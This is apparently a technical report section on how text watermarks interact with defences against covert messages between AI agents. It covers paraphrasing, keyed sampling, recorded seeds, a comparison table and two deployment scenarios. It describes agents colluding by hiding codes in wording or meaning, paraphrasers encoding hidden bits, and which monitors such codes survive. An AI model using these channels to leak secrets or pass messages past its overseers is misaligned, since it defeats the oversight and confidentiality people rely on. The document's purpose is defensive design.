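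A watermark sometimes depends on a covert message. *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet* (Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues, 2026) addresses who may check for a mark. It proposes that a person who suspects that a correspondent is a bot hide a signal in an ordinary-looking message. If a model receives the message, its provider and the person can agree on a shared key, which the provider uses to mark the reply. The person then learns whether a model wrote it. An overseer who paraphrased every incoming message would probably break this provenance tool.

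### Arrangements that ease the conflict

An overseer can often keep a watermark by adding it after the covert signal has been removed, or by keeping agents' messages separate from text for people.

#### A paraphraser that marks its own output

Paraphrasing replaces the original wording, so a trusted system can watermark the new text by using a watermark key to choose the words. In text A, an ideal paraphraser would redraw the 96 wording choices and keep the 4 content choices. An agent could then pass on at most 4 bits instead of 100, while Aaronson's detector would catch about 53% of the copies, down from 57%.

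Fernandez and colleagues tested the marking half of this arrangement, for purposes such as protecting copyrighted documents. It worked well on books and encyclopedia articles. Only about 1 unmarked text in 60,000 would score as high on the watermark test as one rewritten passage from *A Christmas Carol*, and the passage's similarity in meaning to the original was measured at 0.90 out of 1. But the paraphraser also dropped the crumb of cheese from Scrooge's list of foods that might have caused the ghost. This omission hardly matters in a novel, but a paraphraser rewriting an order could drop an item the customer needs.

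When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote long excerpts (4,000 tokens) in one pass, the output shrank to 70% of the original length. Rewriting 500 tokens at a time, with the preceding rewritten text as context, kept 86% of the length and produced a much stronger watermark.

Code was difficult, as it is for ordinary watermarks. At least 90% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's programs worked at every temperature tested, but the detector found practically none of its marks at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Detection reached 41% for the 8-billion-parameter model at temperature 1.4, but only 71% of its programs still worked.

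These experiments did not include colluding agents, so the claim that one rewrite can both remove a code and add a useful mark combines two separate sets of results. The paraphraser could also send hidden messages itself. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, trained two paraphrasers with slightly different styles and switched between them from sentence to sentence to encode a message that a third model could read from the text. The overseer therefore has to control the paraphraser's key and software, and keep the agents' secrets from the paraphraser.

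#### Recorded seeds and keyed sampling

A watermark key and a recorded seed can both supply the random numbers for the same sampling rule. In Gumbel-max sampling, the software picks the token with the largest z + T·g. If R is a random number between 0 and 1, then g = −ln(−ln R), and the choice is the same as picking the largest value of

ln p + g = ln(p / (−ln R))

where p is the token's probability. This is largest for the token with the largest R^(1/p), which is Aaronson's rule. *SOLO* (2026) gives this rule for both vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and many distortion-free watermarks.

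A trusted system could therefore generate the numbers from a key and the preceding tokens, and use them for two checks. A detector can later recompute the numbers from only the key and the text. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) does this for a report of 5,454 tokens, using the four tokens before each position. A verifier that also has the prompt and the model can test whether the server picked the right token at every position.

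Rinberg and colleagues similarly propose using a secret key to generate the random numbers for their check. In the strictest version, a trusted system keeps the key and supplies the numbers one token at a time, so the server cannot plan ahead. They expect supplying the numbers this way to take little time compared with running the model.

The two uses need random numbers computed from different inputs. For verification, the numbers should depend on the request's seed and everything written so far, so that they never repeat. A watermark detector does not have the request, so the numbers can depend only on the key and nearby text. They then repeat whenever a short phrase does, which made 231 positions in the 5,454-token report unusable as fresh evidence. Several answers to the same prompt may also share random numbers and agree more often than independent answers would. *SOLO* notes that some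 systems treat such agreement as a measure of the model's confidence.

A scheme that leaves part of each choice random, such as textGrain, would also need a record of that randomness. Karvonen and colleagues expect their method to extend to other samplers, and it already works with unmodified vLLM. But no published experiment appears to have run both a watermark detector and a seed check on the same outputs, so the combined design is still only inferred from the shared rule.

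#### Fixed formats for agents and marked prose for people

When agents exchange structured data, no person reads the messages, so they do not need a watermark to tell readers that AI generated them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) likewise place messages between agents outside the marking duty if software processes them automatically and no person sees them. The Guidelines also exclude source code, including comments that form part of it, very short outputs, and an agent's intermediate reasoning steps. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

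A company can have its agents communicate in a fixed format and use another model to turn the result into watermarked prose when a person needs it. If that model receives only the approved fields, its text can reveal no more about the agents' secrets than the fields do, so the prose can have as much entropy as the watermark needs. Researchers have tested fixed formats and watermarked prose separately, but the combination appears to be untested.

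Some providers watermark more text than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, watermarks all text from supported models, including text that developers get through its API and agent products. A watermark in a free-text message between agents does little to prevent collusion, but it does not give the agents a key either.

### What each defence does to each signal

The table brings together the effects on a watermark in the wording and on the two kinds of covert code.

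| Defence | Watermark detection | Codes in the wording | Codes in the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing without a mark | Falls sharply after a full rewrite | Mostly removed, but a bit or two can survive | Survive |
| Paraphrasing with a new mark | Good for prose, poor for code | Same as without a mark | Survive |
| Temperature zero | Impossible for schemes that only replace the random draw | Blocks codes in the draw, but can sharpen an agent's own code | Can sharpen them too |
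| Monitoring messages alone | No effect | Finds only codes that change the statistics | Finds only codes that change the statistics |
| Testing the recipient's reaction | No effect | Found a simple code in one simulated market | Rewording test misses them |
| Re-running with recorded seeds | Compatible in principle | Limits a tampered server, but not the model's own code | Limits a tampered server, but not the model's own code |
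| Fixed format with checked answers | Removes the mark | Removed | Limited by the rate of wrong answers |

Setting the temperature to zero is the worst trade-off in the table, because it prevents most watermarks from working and still lets the supplier's agent leak information. Monitoring and re-running don't affect the watermark. A fixed format removes it entirely, which matters only if someone needs to trace the text.

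The situation would be different for watermarks in the meaning of a text. *AliMark* (2026) has the model select sentences whose meaning matches a secret sequence of bits. Its detector also tries merging and splitting sentences to undo changes that paraphrasers often make. Both this kind of watermark and a covert code in the meaning survive rewriting because the meaning is preserved. An overseer who standardised the content of messages to remove the code would therefore remove the watermark too. The easiest solution would be to put the watermark in the paraphraser's wording instead.

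### Two decisions

#### A public chatbot

Suppose a retailer offers customers in the EU a chatbot under its own name, built on another company's model, and most replies are a few hundred tokens of prose. The marking duty applies. The European Commission allows the retailer to rely on the model provider's watermark, but the retailer must still show that its system complies.

The retailer should keep the watermark and an ordinary sampling temperature. Most of its readers are people who have no secret convention for decoding hidden messages, so lowering the temperature would weaken the watermark without preventing much harm. The retailer should also avoid using a model that doesn't watermark its output to adjust the style of the replies, since a full rewrite could remove the watermark. If it needs that step, the rewriting model should add its own watermark.

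Two covert risks remain. A thief on the provider's server could hide data in the replies. The provider can limit this by re-running a random sample of replies with their recorded seeds. Some "customers" may also be other companies' agents, looking for information such as the retailer's purchase prices. The best protection is to keep those prices out of the chatbot's input. A text cannot reveal a secret that did not influence it, and removing the secret leaves the sampling entropy available for the watermark, so the two goals hardly conflict in this case.

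#### Two agents that exchange routine reports

Suppose a company's stock agent sends a supplier's agent one report every working day, or 250 a year. The report gives one of four stock levels and one of four delivery days. The stock agent also has access to the company's confidential purchasing file, including any offer from a rival supplier.

The agents need neither free prose nor a watermark, so the company should send only the two fields. With 16 possible reports, an unchecked agent could still reveal 4 bits a day, so the company has to compare each report with its own stock records and choose the delivery day by a fixed rule.

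Checking reports only afterwards may not be enough, because small leaks add up. Under the bound on leaks through wrong answers, no more than one report in 5,000 can be wrong if the supplier's chance of guessing a yes-or-no fact, equally likely to be true or false, is to stay below 55% over a year. Correcting errors before delivery is easier. The company should also send the reports at a fixed time, so that their timing reveals nothing.

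A manager who wants a monthly summary can get one from a separate model that sees only the approved reports and watermarks its text. Explaining a delivery problem to the supplier in free text is harder. A trusted paraphraser can reword the explanation, but the company should assume that it could still leak one yes-or-no answer. The company should therefore have a different agent, without access to the purchasing file, write the explanation.
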